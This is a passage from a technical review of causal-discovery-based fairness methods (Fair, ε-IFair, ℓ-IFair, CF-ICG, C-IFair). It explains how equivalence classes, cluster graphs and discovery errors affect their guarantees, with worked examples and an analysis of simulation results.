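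A cluster DAG can contain more information than tiers ordered in time, because it can rule out an edge between two clusters, whereas tiers can only prevent arrows from pointing backwards. Ruiz de Vargas and colleagues give the example C₁ → C₃ ← C₂, in which C₁ and C₂ have no edge between them.

CLOC's output cannot serve directly as this background knowledge, because Cluster-PC needs every edge between clusters to have a direction. The cluster DAG must also be correct, since no test can restore an edge that it leaves out. In an audit, the cluster DAG should therefore include an arrow from gender to the hiring decision, even if the analyst doubts that there is a direct effect. Cluster-PC can delete the arrow if the data support doing so. Without the arrow, Cluster-PC will never report direct discrimination, even if it occurred.

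## What fairness methods can conclude from a variable-level equivalence class

A fairness method that starts from a CPDAG must handle undirected edges. Background knowledge determines the direction of some of them. For the rest, the method can avoid every feature whose role is unclear, or it can limit unfairness under every possible direction. The four methods below all use graphs over single variables and assume causal sufficiency.

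### Background knowledge and the MPDAG

In the earlier example of gender, a medical result and hiring, the CPDAG was A — M — Y. If no other variable in the data causes gender, the first edge must be A → M. Meek's first rule then orients the second edge as M → Y, because the opposite direction would make M a collider. The assumption about gender therefore also implies that the medical result influences hiring.

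The result is an MPDAG (maximally oriented partially directed acyclic graph), in which Meek's rules have directed every edge whose direction follows from the background knowledge. It represents the DAGs in the equivalence class that agree with that knowledge.

*Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (Zuo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard procedure, which adds one known arrow at a time and applies Meek's rules after each. It needs a fourth rule that PC does not. Given X → Z → Y, X — W — Y and any edge between W and Z, with no edge between X and Y, the rule directs W → Y. If Y pointed to W, then Z and X would have to point to W to avoid loops, and X → W ← Y would be a new collider.

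An MPDAG can still contain undirected edges. In the earlier graph with eight possible DAGs, for example, the edge between education and the test score stays undirected even if we assume that nothing causes gender.

The procedure fails if the background knowledge contradicts an arrow already in the graph, which can happen when a test result is wrong. In their simulations, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) overwrite the learned edge with the known arrow (*A Local Method for Satisfying Interventional Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graphs*). On real data, Su, Tan and colleagues delete all arrows into gender or race (*Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs*). Deleting an arrow is riskier than reversing it. An arrow from education to gender has the wrong direction but still reflects a dependence between them, and deleting it may make education look unaffected by gender.

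### When the sensitive attribute can have causes

A person's sex at birth precedes their education, job and salary, so none of these can cause it. Zuo and colleagues argue that most sensitive attributes have no causes in the graph. They follow Kusner and colleagues, who suggest that any measured feature that causes a sensitive attribute should count as sensitive too. For example, place of origin may influence religion.

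This is not convincing for every attribute. In OULAD, a dataset of university students, disability is a sensitive attribute, and Li and colleagues allow it to have causes. Age, education and income can all affect whether someone marries, and it would be odd to treat all three as sensitive just because marital status is.

Even for sex, the assumption can lead to a false arrow if the dataset covers only part of the population. Suppose half of all men and half of all women have a degree, and that 20% of men, 20% of women with a degree and 10% of women without one apply to a firm. In a dataset of the applicants, 50% of the men and 67% of the women have a degree. PC keeps the edge between sex and education, and the background knowledge directs it from sex to education, although sex has no effect on education in the full population.

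A hidden common cause has the same effect. If region influences both nationality and schooling but is not recorded, an algorithm given the knowledge that no measured feature causes nationality will draw a false arrow from nationality to schooling. A model builder who relies on this arrow will usually lose accuracy by avoiding a harmless feature, while an auditor will report an effect that does not exist.

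### Using only features that are safe in every DAG

Kusner and colleagues proved that a prediction is counterfactually fair if it uses only non-descendants of the sensitive attribute. In an MPDAG, a feature may be a descendant in some DAGs and not in others, so Zuo and colleagues sort features into three classes:

- A definite descendant of A is a descendant in every DAG that the MPDAG represents.
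- A definite non-descendant is a descendant in none of them.
- A possible descendant is a descendant in some but not all.

Suppose the sensitive attribute is disability, and the other features are an applicant's years of manual work, weekly hours in their last job, and last salary. Disability reduces both years and hours, and these two determine salary. The CPDAG is

years — disability — hours, with years → salary ← hours

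The two undirected edges allow three DAGs. In the first, disability influences both years and hours. In the second, years influences disability, which influences hours. In the third, hours influences disability, which influences years. The equivalence class excludes the fourth combination, in which both years and hours influence disability, because it would create a new collider. Years and hours are therefore possible descendants of disability. Salary is a definite descendant, because disability influences at least one of salary's causes in every DAG.

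Zuo and colleagues turn this reasoning into a criterion that does not require listing the DAGs. A feature W is a definite non-descendant of A if no path from A to W could have all its arrows pointing forwards. This also rules out paths on which an arrow outside the path leads from a later variable back to an earlier one. To find the definite descendants, one collects the neighbours of A through which such a path could reach W, counting only paths without shortcuts (edges between variables that are not consecutive on the path). Zuo and colleagues call these neighbours the critical set. W is a definite descendant exactly when at least one of these holds:

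- A has an arrow into the critical set.
- The critical set contains two variables with no edge between them.

In the example, the critical set for salary contains years and hours. They share no edge, so they cannot both point to disability. Disability must therefore point to at least one of them, and both already have arrows into salary.

If A has no causes, every edge at A points outwards and every other variable is either a definite descendant of A or a definite non-descendant. In the MPDAG above, for instance, the edge between education and the test score stays undirected, but both features are descendants of gender whichever way that edge points. In this case, a designer can choose the safe features as reliably as with the full DAG.

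In that case, the designer barely needs a graph to choose them. Every unblocked path from gender then follows the arrows, so under faithfulness and causal sufficiency a feature is a descendant of gender exactly when the two are dependent. The safe features are also jointly independent of gender, so predictions based on them have the same distribution for men and women. A model that uses only these features therefore satisfies both the causal criterion and the simplest statistical one, equal recommendation rates. With a finite sample, the graph may still help, because it can include a long chain of effects whose combined correlation is too weak to detect directly.

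Zuo and colleagues propose two models. Fair uses only definite non-descendants. FairRelax adds the possible descendants, which improves accuracy but removes the guarantee. In the disability example, Fair has no features left, and FairRelax uses years and hours even though disability reduces both.

The accuracy Fair loses depends on how many features the sensitive attribute influences. In simulations with ten variables, the root mean squared error was 0.62 with all features and 1.14 with Fair, but it was 1.07 for a model that used only the non-descendants in the true DAG. Most of the loss therefore came from excluding descendants, and only a little from not knowing the graph. In a dataset of 395 school students, the learned graph had only four descendants of sex: study time, going out, and drinking on weekdays and at weekends. Leaving them out raised the error only from 3.49 to 3.51.

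### ε-IFair: penalising the effect of the sensitive attribute

*Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2024) lets the model use all the features and penalises it for unfairness during training. This method, ε-IFair, can be used where Fair cannot. In the paper's Credit Risk data, for example, age is the sensitive attribute and every other feature is a descendant of it, so Fair has no features to use.

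The method first learns an MPDAG over the features, leaving out the outcome. It then adds the prediction Ŷ as a new node with an arrow from every feature, since the model may use any of them. Zuo and colleagues prove that the enlarged graph is still an MPDAG, so the usual rules for computing the effects of interventions apply to it.

To compute the effect of an intervention, the method groups variables that undirected edges connect and puts the groups in causal order. Let S be the variables that the intervention fixes, and V₁, V₂ and so on the groups of remaining variables. Then

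P(ŷ | do(s)) = Σ P(ŷ | v) · Π_i P(v_i | parents of V_i)

where the sum runs over all values of the remaining variables. In the graph gender → education, gender → score, education — score, the intervention fixes gender, and education and the score form one group. The method draws both together from their joint distribution for the chosen gender. It never needs to know which of them influences the other.

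This works if and only if no undirected edge connects a variable in S to one outside it. When the analyst treats no feature as admissible, S contains only A, and the condition is that no undirected edge touches A, which holds exactly when A has no possible descendants. Interventional fairness also fixes the admissible features, so S includes them. An undirected edge between A and an admissible feature then doesn't violate the condition, but one between an admissible feature and any feature outside S does.

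Suppose the test score is admissible and education is not. The direction of the undirected edge between them then matters, even though nothing causes gender. In a hypothetical dataset, men have on average half a unit more education than women. The score is education plus noise, with 1.5 points added for men, and the noise in education and in the score each has variance 1. If education influences the score, fixing the score does not change education, and men still have half a unit more. If the score influences education, the same data imply that being a man lowers education by half a unit when the score is fixed. A model that rewards education would therefore favour men under the first graph and women under the second.

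For such cases, Zuo and colleagues list the valid directions of the problematic edges, compute the unfairness for each and penalise the average. This average can be low even when the effect in the true graph is large.

The training objective is

average prediction loss + λ · distance between the two distributions of Ŷ

The two distributions come from setting the sensitive attribute to two values. The method fits a model for each group of variables, simulates data under both interventions, and measures the distance with the maximum mean discrepancy, which uses a kernel to compare two samples. The ε in the name refers to a definition that lets the two probabilities differ by at most ε. The analyst chooses λ, not ε, so the analyst has to measure how unfair the finished model is.

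Interventional fairness requires equality at every value of the admissible features, but in the experiments the training penalty fixes each feature at its mean. A model could therefore treat men and women alike at the average test score and differently at a high one. Zuo and colleagues suggest averaging the penalty over several values, which would reduce this problem.

### ℓ-IFair: considering every possible set of parents

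The method of Li and colleagues, which later comparisons call ℓ-IFair, does not require the edges around A to be directed. It adjusts for the parents of A, which always form a valid adjustment set for the effect of A on a prediction. If the parents are uncertain, the method tries every possible parent set.

Finding these sets requires only the part of the graph around A. Each set contains the parents that the graph already shows, plus a subset of A's undirected neighbours. The members of this subset become parents of A, and the other undirected neighbours become children. In a CPDAG, a subset is allowed exactly when every two of its members share an edge, since otherwise A would become a new collider. In an MPDAG, the choice must also not create a loop of three arrows.

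A variable with ten undirected neighbours that have no edges between them has only 11 possible parent sets: the empty set and each neighbour on its own. If all ten neighbours are connected to each other, there are 1,024. In the earlier graph, which represents eight DAGs, gender has four possible parent sets.

In the disability example, the possible parent sets are the empty set, years alone and hours alone. Suppose disability lowers years and hours by one unit each, and salary is years plus hours plus noise. The table shows the effect of disability on three scores that a firm might use.

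| Parents of disability | Adjust for | 2 × years + hours | years − hours | salary − years − hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (the true graph) | Nothing | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Years | Years | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Hours | Hours | −2 | −1 | 0 |

If years of manual work influence disability, for example, an intervention on disability changes hours but not years, so the first score falls by only one point. The effect on this score is three points in the worst case, and ε-IFair would penalise the average effect, which is two points.

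Li and colleagues use a similar example to argue for including descendants of A. A score equal to the difference between the two features is exactly fair in their true graph, because the two effects cancel. In the other two DAGs in the table, however, disability changes the difference by one point, so their worst-case penalty would count against this score. The last score in the table is a better argument for using all the features. It measures how far someone's salary exceeds what their years and hours predict, and disability has no effect on it in any of the three DAGs. Fair would never produce this score, because it excludes all three features.

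The method trains its models in turn. For each possible parent set, it estimates the probability that a person has the sensitive attribute given those parents. It uses these probabilities to weight the predictions, and fits a model τ of the effect of A on the prediction for each person. It then updates the prediction model to minimise

average squared error + λ · max over parent sets of the average of max(|τ| − C, 0)

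Here C is an effect size that the designer is willing to tolerate. The two steps alternate until training ends.

The average of τ over everyone estimates the average effect of A. The values of τ for individuals are harder to interpret, because the model for τ uses all the features, including any that A has changed. Suppose nothing causes gender, the groups are equally large, and a model gives everyone a score of 1. For an applicant whose features suggest a 90% chance of being a man, the weighting gives τ = 1.6, although gender cannot affect a constant score. The penalty may therefore push the model away from some fair predictions.

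Errors far from A do little harm to ℓ-IFair. If nothing causes gender, the only possible parent set is empty, and the average effect is the gap between the mean predictions for men and women. That gap includes the effect of gender through education even if PC has missed the edge between them. ε-IFair simulates data from the whole graph, so it would miss this effect.

Li and colleagues' definition of fairness does not include admissible features, but they suggest handling such features by adding them to A. A single adjustment set is not always enough for this approach. Suppose gender influences education, education influences an admissible test score, and the model uses both education and the score. Adjusting for education removes the unfair effect that the auditor wants to measure, but if the auditor doesn't adjust for it, education confounds the relationship between the score and the prediction.

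### CF-ICG: bounds on counterfactual unfairness

CF-ICG, the method of Su and colleagues (2026), returns to counterfactual fairness but allows the model to use descendants of A. It concerns what the model would have predicted for people in one group if they had belonged to another, given certain observed features, which Su and colleagues call the context. A context might be "women with a clear medical result", or it might include every feature and so describe individuals.

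A context causes difficulties if A may have influenced it. A woman with a clear medical result might have had a different result as a man, and the data do not show which women this applies to. Su and colleagues therefore treat the counterfactual as computable when the context contains no definite or possible descendants of A. Otherwise they derive lower and upper bounds by considering each combination of possible descendants in the context. Each additional possible descendant doubles the number of combinations, but there are still usually far fewer combinations than DAGs.

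Their formula for the computable case seems to leave out A's effect on the other features. As printed, it changes A in the prediction model but keeps the other features distributed as they are in the person's actual group. For a model that ignores gender and uses only a test score that gender affects, the formula would give zero unfairness. A full calculation would also have to change the score.

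To classify the features, CF-ICG learns the graph around A and then runs more independence tests. If a test fails to reject independence between a feature and A given A's parents, the method labels the feature a definite non-descendant, which makes it look safe. The significance level therefore affects both the graph and the classification. Su and colleagues use α = 0.01 for PC. Suppose the classification uses the same level with the Fisher z test, and gender has no parents and a true correlation of 0.05 with some feature. With 1,000 people, the method would label this feature a definite non-descendant in about 84% of samples.

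The last step adjusts an existing model. It replaces each prediction with a randomly drawn one, using probabilities that depend on the original prediction, the features and A. An optimisation chooses these probabilities to keep the new predictions accurate while keeping both bounds on the counterfactual within C of the actual prediction rate. Since the adjustment is random, two applicants with identical records can receive different decisions.

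### What the guarantees depend on

| Method | Fairness notion | Graph needed | Discovery algorithm in the real-data experiments | Treatment of undirected edges | Guarantee if the CPDAG is correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fair (Zuo and colleagues) | Counterfactual | Any CPDAG or MPDAG | GES | Excludes possible descendants of A | Exact fairness |
| ε-IFair (Zuo and colleagues) | Interventional | MPDAG with no undirected edge between the fixed variables and the rest | GES | Harmless elsewhere; averages over directions if the condition fails | A valid formula for the effect, but no fixed limit on unfairness |
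| ℓ-IFair (Li and colleagues) | Interventional, without admissible features | The part of a CPDAG or MPDAG around A | PC | Tries every possible parent set and penalises the worst | The true parent set is among those tried, but the penalty sets no fixed limit |
| CF-ICG (Su and colleagues) | Counterfactual, within a context | The part of a CPDAG around A, plus independence tests | PC, α = 0.01 | Bounds the effect over possible descendants | Unfairness within C, if the formula and bounds are valid |

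Every guarantee in the last column assumes a correct CPDAG. Considering all the DAGs in an equivalence class does not help if a wrong test result has led to the wrong class.

The disability example shows how easily this can happen. Leave out salary, and suppose that 5% of applicants are disabled and the noise in years and hours has variance 1. Disability lowers both features, so they are correlated, but only at about 0.045 because so few applicants are disabled. With 1,000 applicants and α = 0.01, PC misses this correlation in about 87% of samples. It then deletes the edge between years and hours without conditioning on disability, and concludes that disability is a collider:

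years → disability ← hours

Both edges are now directed the wrong way. Fair treats years and hours as safe. ε-IFair simulates an intervention on disability that leaves both unchanged. ℓ-IFair adjusts for both and finds no average effect, and CF-ICG labels both definite non-descendants. All four methods could therefore accept the score 2 × years + hours, which in reality lowers disabled applicants' scores by three points. Raising α to 0.05 only reduces the share of samples with this error to about 70%, but with as many rows as Adult, the error would almost never occur.

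Experiments confirm that exact fairness is no longer guaranteed when the graph contains errors. When Zuo and colleagues learned the graph with GES instead of deriving it from the true DAG, the average unfairness of Fair in ten-variable simulations rose from zero to 0.079, compared with 0.264 for a model that used every feature. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an inaccurate CPDAG can cause fairness violations, but they expect these to be mild. As Su and colleagues removed or reversed more edges in their simulations, CF-ICG deteriorated less than its competitors, but no theorem limits how much unfairness such errors can cause.

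Real data provide a weaker check because nobody knows the true graph. In their real-data tests, Su and colleagues drew a DAG at random from the learned equivalence class and treated it as the truth. Zuo and colleagues did the same in their 2022 experiment on the school students, where Fair had an unfairness of exactly zero. This result was inevitable because the DAG used to generate the counterfactual data came from the same learned class that Fair used to choose its features.

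## Enforcing fairness from a cluster-level equivalence class

Chikahara's method, C-IFair, trains a fair prediction model from a cluster CPDAG, without needing the causal relations between variables inside a cluster. Like ℓ-IFair, it tries every possible set of parents of the sensitive attribute and penalises the worst result. In C-IFair, the sensitive attribute A is a cluster, such as gender and nationality together, and its parents are clusters too.

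Like ε-IFair, C-IFair learns a graph over the features and then adds the prediction as a node. To isolate the effect of A on the prediction, it must block every back-door path, that is, every path from A to the prediction that starts with an arrow into A.

### Finding the possible parents of A

As in ℓ-IFair, each candidate set consists of the known parents of A plus a subset S of its undirected neighbours, and the other undirected neighbours become children. According to Chikahara's first theorem, S is possible exactly when it meets two conditions:

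- **Compatible colliders.** Any two clusters in S either share an edge or have a never-connecting arc at A.
- **No directed cycle.** No path of existing arrows leads from an undirected neighbour outside S to a member of S.

The first condition matters because two parents without an edge between them make A a collider. A marginally connecting arc rules out a collider, while a never-connecting arc allows one. With a conditionally connecting arc, CLOC would already have directed both edges. The second condition prevents loops such as A → V → U → A. It is redundant in an ordinary CPDAG, where arrows never lead from one undirected neighbour of a variable to another, but not in a cluster CPDAG, where they can.

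Suppose A contains gender and nationality. Its two undirected neighbours are a medical result (U) and a language score (V), which share no edge. If nationality affects both, U and V are dependent but become independent given A. The arc at A is then marginally connecting, and A has three possible parent sets. If instead gender affects only the medical result, nationality affects only the language score, and gender and nationality are independent, then U and V are independent whether or not we condition on A. The arc is then never-connecting, and all four subsets of {U, V} are possible parent sets.

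Let each effect be one unit, and let the prediction be the sum of the medical result and the language score. The table shows the gap that C-IFair would measure after adjusting for each set. In the first case the gap is between natives and foreigners, and in the second it is between native men and foreign women.

| Possible parents of A | Marginally connecting arc | Never-connecting arc |
| --- | --- | --- |
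| None (the true graph) | 2 | 2 |
| Medical result | 1 | 1 |
| Language score | 1 | 1 |
| Both | Not possible | 0 |

The largest gap is the true one in both cases. In general, the worst case is at least as large as the true effect if the true parent set is among the candidates. Additional candidates can only make the penalty stricter than necessary.

Such unnecessary candidates occur, for example, when A contains disability and marital status. Age affects income and years of manual work, years of manual work affect disability, and income affects marital status, so the four clusters form a ring. A ring without a directed cycle must have a collider, and the marginally connecting arcs rule out every cluster except A. Years of manual work and income must therefore both be parents of A. CLOC's orientation rules leave all four edges undirected in this graph, although Anand and colleagues present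 the rules as complete. C-IFair would therefore try four parent sets when only one is possible.

### When connection marks enlarge the adjustment set

In an ordinary DAG, adjusting for the parents of A blocks every back-door path. In a cluster graph, however, a never-connecting arc blocks a path unless the adjustment set includes a cluster that appears in the arc's connection mark. Chikahara's second theorem therefore guarantees that a parent set is sufficient only if none of its members appears in a connection mark.

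In the earlier example, gender affects a physical score, and the firm calculates an overall score from the physical score and education. The two scores form the tests cluster. Suppose the overall score determines who gets a posting to heavy work, and heavy work can cause disability, the sensitive attribute. The posting is then a parent of disability, and it also appears in a connection mark because conditioning on it but not on the tests cluster makes gender and education dependent.

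In such cases, C-IFair starts at the marked parent P and examines triples P — Q — R that lead away from it. What it does depends on the arc at Q:

- If the arc is marginally connecting, it adds Q to the adjustment set.
- If the arc is never-connecting, it adds Q, and continues beyond Q if the set contains a cluster that the arc's connection mark names.
- If the arc is conditionally connecting, it adds nothing. If the set already contains Q or a possible descendant of Q, and no separation mark applies, it returns "unidentifiable".

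In the example, the algorithm adds the tests cluster, so the adjustment set becomes the posting and the tests. The algorithm must use possible descendants because undirected edges leave the true descendants uncertain. It repeats the checks on the finished set, since a cluster added late could open a collider that had passed an earlier check. Chikahara's third theorem is that any set the algorithm returns blocks every back-door path in every cluster DAG of the class in which A has the parents in question.

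Now suppose that salary also affects disability, and that the posting and work experience both affect salary. The parents of disability are then the posting and salary. The algorithm examines posting → salary ← experience, finds that the collider, salary, is already in the set, and returns "unidentifiable".

C-IFair then splits the clusters that appear in connection marks into single variables, learns the graph again with CLOC, and restarts the search. In this example the posting is already a single variable, so C-IFair has to split the tests cluster, which contains the collider. Once every node is a single variable, no marks are needed and the parents are enough. Refinement takes at most as many rounds as there are clusters. Chikahara considers the extra work negligible compared with learning a graph over all the variables, although each split loses some of the benefit of clustering.

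For an intervention on A alone, this step seems unnecessary. The first variable after A on any back-door path points into A. It belongs to a parent cluster and is not a collider on the path, so adjusting for the parent clusters blocks the path. In the example, adjusting for the posting blocks disability ← posting → salary ← experience, so the posting and salary were a valid adjustment set before this step. The rule for never-connecting arcs does not account for the middle cluster being in the adjustment set.

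Adding clusters can even do harm, because the published algorithm does not check whether they are effects of A. Suppose the posting affects bonuses, disability affects working hours, working hours affect savings, and the analyst puts bonuses and hours in one cluster. The algorithm can then add this cluster, and adjusting for hours hides the effect that disability has on savings through hours. Chikahara's third theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns only back-door paths.

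### Measuring the largest discrepancy

For each candidate set, C-IFair estimates how the predictions would be distributed if everyone had the value a for the sensitive features and x for the admissible ones. It takes the people who have these values and weights each of them by 1/π, where π is the estimated probability of having those values given the person's adjustment clusters. For example, a person with a π of 5% counts 20 times. The weighting makes each group resemble the whole population in the adjustment clusters.

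C-IFair compares the resulting distributions with the kernel maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. A kernel k(y, y′) measures the similarity of two predictions. The Gaussian kernel, for example, is 1 if they are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If Y and Y′ are independent draws from a distribution P, and W and W′ are independent draws from Q, the squared form that Chikahara uses is

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(Y, Y′)] + E[k(W, W′)] − 2E[k(Y, W)]

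With a Gaussian kernel, this is zero only if P and Q are identical. For yes-or-no predictions, it is proportional to the square of the gap between the two recommendation rates. For numerical scores, it also detects differences that comparing averages would miss. For example, if men and women have the same average score but men's scores vary more, a firm that hires the top 10% will hire mostly men.

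The unfairness penalty is the largest total discrepancy over the candidate sets m:

g = max_m Σ_x Σ_{a,a′} MMD_m(P(Ŷ | do(a), do(x)), P(Ŷ | do(a′), do(x)))

Training minimises the average prediction loss plus λ · g. As with ε-IFair and ℓ-IFair, this sets no fixed limit on the remaining unfairness.

Two techniques reduce the computation needed for the penalty. The barycentre form compares each group with an equal mixture of all the groups instead of comparing every pair of groups, so eight groups need 8 comparisons instead of 28. For squared distances, the two totals differ only by a constant factor, so either can serve as the penalty. Random Fourier features replace the kernel with 128 random cosine functions. The computer then averages these functions over each group instead of comparing every pair of people. This saves a lot of computation on a large dataset, but only about half in a batch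 of 256 people, the batch size in Chikahara's experiments.

The penalty in these experiments is not quite a worst case. A true maximum jumps from one candidate set to another during training, so C-IFair replaces it with a smooth approximation called Mellowmax:

(1/ω) ln[(1/M) Σ_m exp(ω g_m)]

Here M is the number of candidate sets and g_m is the total discrepancy for set m. The expression approaches the maximum discrepancy when ω is large and the average when ω is small. Chikahara sets ω to 10. At that value, four candidate sets with discrepancies of 0.06, 0, 0 and 0 give 0.019, much closer to the average of 0.015 than to the maximum. With ω = 100 they would give 0.046. Impossible parent sets can therefore weaken the penalty as well as strengthen it, although Chikahara found that the results changed little with ω.

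### Admissible features

C-IFair requires discrete sensitive and admissible features, so an analyst would have to divide a physical test score into categories. The number of combinations of feature values grows quickly as features are added. Three binary sensitive features and three binary admissible ones, as in some of Chikahara's simulations, give 64 combinations, so a batch of 256 people has an average of four per combination.

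A more basic problem, which ℓ-IFair shares, is that a single adjustment set may not be enough when some features are admissible. In the earlier example, gender influences education, and education influences an admissible test score. Chikahara applies the same search for back-door paths to the admissible features, so C-IFair adjusts for education as a parent of the score. A model that relies on education alone would then receive a penalty of zero.

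ε-IFair avoids this error if the relevant edges are directed. Its formula, from Zuo and colleagues, simulates education separately for each gender while holding the test score fixed.

### What clustering gains and loses

The main gain is the smaller graph. C-IFair also allows undirected edges at A, unlike ε-IFair.

A drawback of clustering is that it can leave more edges undirected. In Chikahara's hiring example, the cluster graph has two undirected edges at the cluster of gender and nationality, while the variable-level graph has only one at either feature. One undirected edge allows two parent sets, whereas two usually allow three or four. Splitting clusters can reverse this effect. In simulations with ten clusters, denser graphs had fewer candidate parent sets on average, mainly because refinement directed more edges, though some datasets still had as many as 64.

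C-IFair also has to adjust for whole clusters. If a cluster contains two medical results and only one affects A, C-IFair adjusts for both. The extra variable may predict A well without causing it, which makes the weights more extreme and the estimates less stable.

Background knowledge could eliminate many candidates, but C-IFair has no general way to use it. Chikahara describes a cluster version of the MPDAG as highly non-trivial future work. If nothing in the data can cause any of the sensitive features, the only possible parent set is empty, as with ℓ-IFair, and if there are also no admissible features, no graph is needed. For an attribute such as gender, the learned graph can therefore add impossible parent sets to a problem the analyst could have solved without it. C-IFair is more useful for attributes with plausible causes, such as disability.

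C-IFair also assumes that there are no hidden common causes. Replacing CLOC with LC-CLOC, the extension by Anand and colleagues, would not be enough to remove this assumption, because adjusting for the measured parents of A would not block a back-door path through a hidden common cause.

### Forming the clusters without creating cycles

An analyst cannot group the sensitive features freely, because the partition must be admissible. Suppose gender affects education and education affects marital status. If gender and marital status form the sensitive cluster A, then education is both an effect and a cause of A, which creates a cycle. This partition therefore has no cluster DAG, and Chikahara's theorems do not apply.

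Adding education to the sensitive cluster would remove the cycle, but the model would then also have to treat people with different levels of education alike. The analyst could instead run the method separately for gender and for marital status, but this could miss discrimination against a particular combination, such as married women.

Admissible features can cause the same problem. If a firm tests applicants, trains those who do badly and tests them again, the two scores cannot form one cluster unless the cluster also includes the training. Treating the training as admissible would need a separate justification, because access to it might be discriminatory.

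Chikahara acknowledges this limitation and suggests building on the work of Yvernes and colleagues, who allow cycles between clusters. In simulations with inadmissible partitions, C-IFair still ran but lost most of its advantage over simpler methods.

### Discovery settings and their effect on fairness

Chikahara's comparison uses a different discovery algorithm for each of the three methods that penalise unfairness:

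| Method | Nodes | Algorithm | Software | Test or score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C-IFair | Clusters | CLOC | Fisher z test from causal-learn | α = 0.01 |
| ℓ-IFair | Variables | PC | causal-learn | Fisher z, α = 0.01 |
| ε-IFair | Variables | GES | TETRAD | Default settings |

Chikahara also chose the penalty weight λ differently for each method. For C-IFair, Chikahara used a validation set. For ε-IFair, Chikahara searched over the values that Zuo and colleagues commonly use, and for ℓ-IFair, kept the default value in its published code. A difference in results could therefore reflect the choice of λ as well as the quality of the graph.

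α = 0.01 has different consequences in CLOC and PC because CLOC runs an additional test before it declares a collider. In the earlier disability example with 1,000 people, PC usually missed the weak correlation between years of manual work and weekly hours, and wrongly made both causes of disability. CLOC would miss the correlation just as often, but it would then test years and hours again given disability. Since they are independent given disability, this test finds a dependence in only about 1% of samples.

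CLOC would therefore nearly always draw a never-connecting arc and leave both edges undirected. C-IFair would try four parent sets, including the correct empty one, and could detect a three-point effect on disabled applicants' scores that all the variable-level methods could miss. The additional test provides this protection and would do so even if every cluster contained a single variable.

The additional test can also introduce an error, because a false rejection directs both edges into A. In the case where gender affects a medical result and nationality affects a language score, this error leaves the pair of results as the only candidate set, and the measured gap falls from two units to zero. At α = 0.01, the error occurs in about 1% of datasets if each result is a single variable. If each result is a cluster of three and CLOC tests every pair of variables without a correction, the rate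 can reach about 9%.

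## Simulations in which the true graph is known

In a simulation, the researcher writes the equations that generate the data, and so can compare a learned graph with the true one. The researcher can also change the sensitive attribute in the equations and see how much a model's predictions change. Neither check is possible with real data. In the most informative experiment of this kind, Chikahara ran the same fairness methods twice, once with a learned graph and once with the true equivalence class.

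### The simulated datasets

Chikahara generated random DAGs over 15, 30 and 45 variables, with an average of two neighbours per variable, and grouped the variables in threes to give 5, 10 and 15 clusters. Each size has 20 datasets of 5,000 rows. The sensitive attribute is a cluster of three binary variables, which define eight groups of people. The other feature clusters are binary or continuous at random, and the outcome is continuous.

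In the linear datasets, each continuous variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus Gaussian noise, with weights between 0.5 and 2 in absolute value. For a binary variable, the weighted sum determines the probability that it equals 1. In the nonlinear datasets, the sum first passes through a sine, a cosine or a hyperbolic tangent. The sensitive features affect the outcome directly, with weights five times as large as those of other features.

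Unfairness is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the distributions of predictions under different interventions on the sensitive cluster. The true equations generate the data for these interventions, so errors in the learned graph do not affect the measurement.

Chikahara describes the partitions as random, but grouping variables without regard to causal order would usually create a cycle between clusters in graphs like these. Since a separate experiment covers inadmissible partitions, the main one presumably used only admissible ones, but the paper does not explain how Chikahara found them.

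### Results with learned graphs

The table gives means and standard deviations over the 20 linear datasets of each size. Full uses every feature and has no fairness penalty. Oracle uses only the true non-descendants of the sensitive features. RMSE is the root mean squared error of the predictions.

| Method | Unfairness, 5 clusters | Unfairness, 10 clusters | Unfairness, 15 clusters | RMSE, 5 clusters | RMSE, 10 clusters | RMSE, 15 clusters |
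| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.957 ± 0.037 | 0.977 ± 0.044 | 1.069 ± 0.143 |
| Full | 0.259 ± 0.129 | 0.229 ± 0.136 | 0.081 ± 0.117 | 0.523 ± 0.195 | 0.483 ± 0.195 | 0.554 ± 0.210 |
| ε-IFair | 0.069 ± 0.031 | 0.071 ± 0.011 | 0.040 ± 0.011 | 0.647 ± 0.030 | 0.663 ± 0.062 | 0.671 ± 0.044 |
| ℓ-IFair | 0.069 ± 0.081 | 0.072 ± 0.052 | 0.052 ± 0.052 | 0.875 ± 0.028 | 0.964 ± 0.049 | 0.764 ± 0.049 |
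| C-IFair | 0.060 ± 0.054 | 0.056 ± 0.052 | 0.020 ± 0.036 | 0.643 ± 0.127 | 0.660 ± 0.123 | 0.669 ± 0.171 |

C-IFair has the lowest average unfairness of the three penalised methods at every size, but with 5 clusters the gaps are much smaller than the variation between datasets. C-IFair's 0.060 ± 0.054 and ℓ-IFair's 0.069 ± 0.081 differ by less than half the standard error of the difference, assuming the two sets of results are independent. The gaps with 10 clusters are only slightly more convincing. With 15 clusters, C-IFair leads both competitors by a little over two standard errors, which is reasonable evidence of a real advantage. All the methods ran on the same datasets, so comparing them dataset by dataset would be more precise, but the paper reports only averages.

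With 15 clusters, the standard deviation of C-IFair's unfairness is nearly twice the mean. Unfairness cannot be negative, so most of these datasets must have had very little of it and a few must have had much more. An employer who applies the method once cannot rely on getting the average.

ε-IFair and C-IFair are almost equally accurate. ℓ-IFair is much less accurate, possibly because Chikahara kept its default penalty weight. Also, the published version of ℓ-IFair handles a single binary attribute, and the paper does not explain how it applied the method to eight groups.

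The noise in the outcome has a variance of 1, so RMSEs below 1 mean that the outcome must have been on a different scale, probably one with unit variance. If so, predicting the mean for everyone would do at least as well as Oracle, with an RMSE of about 1 and no unfairness. In the nonlinear datasets, even Full has an RMSE of 0.91 to 0.93, so there is little accuracy to lose.

Leaving out the sensitive features, as the Unaware model does, is also a strong baseline. With 5 linear clusters, Unaware has an unfairness of 0.071, compared with 0.259 for Full. The artificially large direct effects probably explain much of this drop, and removing them requires no graph. A graph is useful for the remaining indirect effects, but the three penalised methods do hardly better there than Unaware when they have to learn the graph.

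### The same methods with the true equivalence class

Chikahara then gave each method the true CPDAG, or the true cluster CPDAG for C-IFair. This removes the errors of causal discovery but leaves the ambiguity about undirected edges. The next table shows unfairness on the linear datasets.

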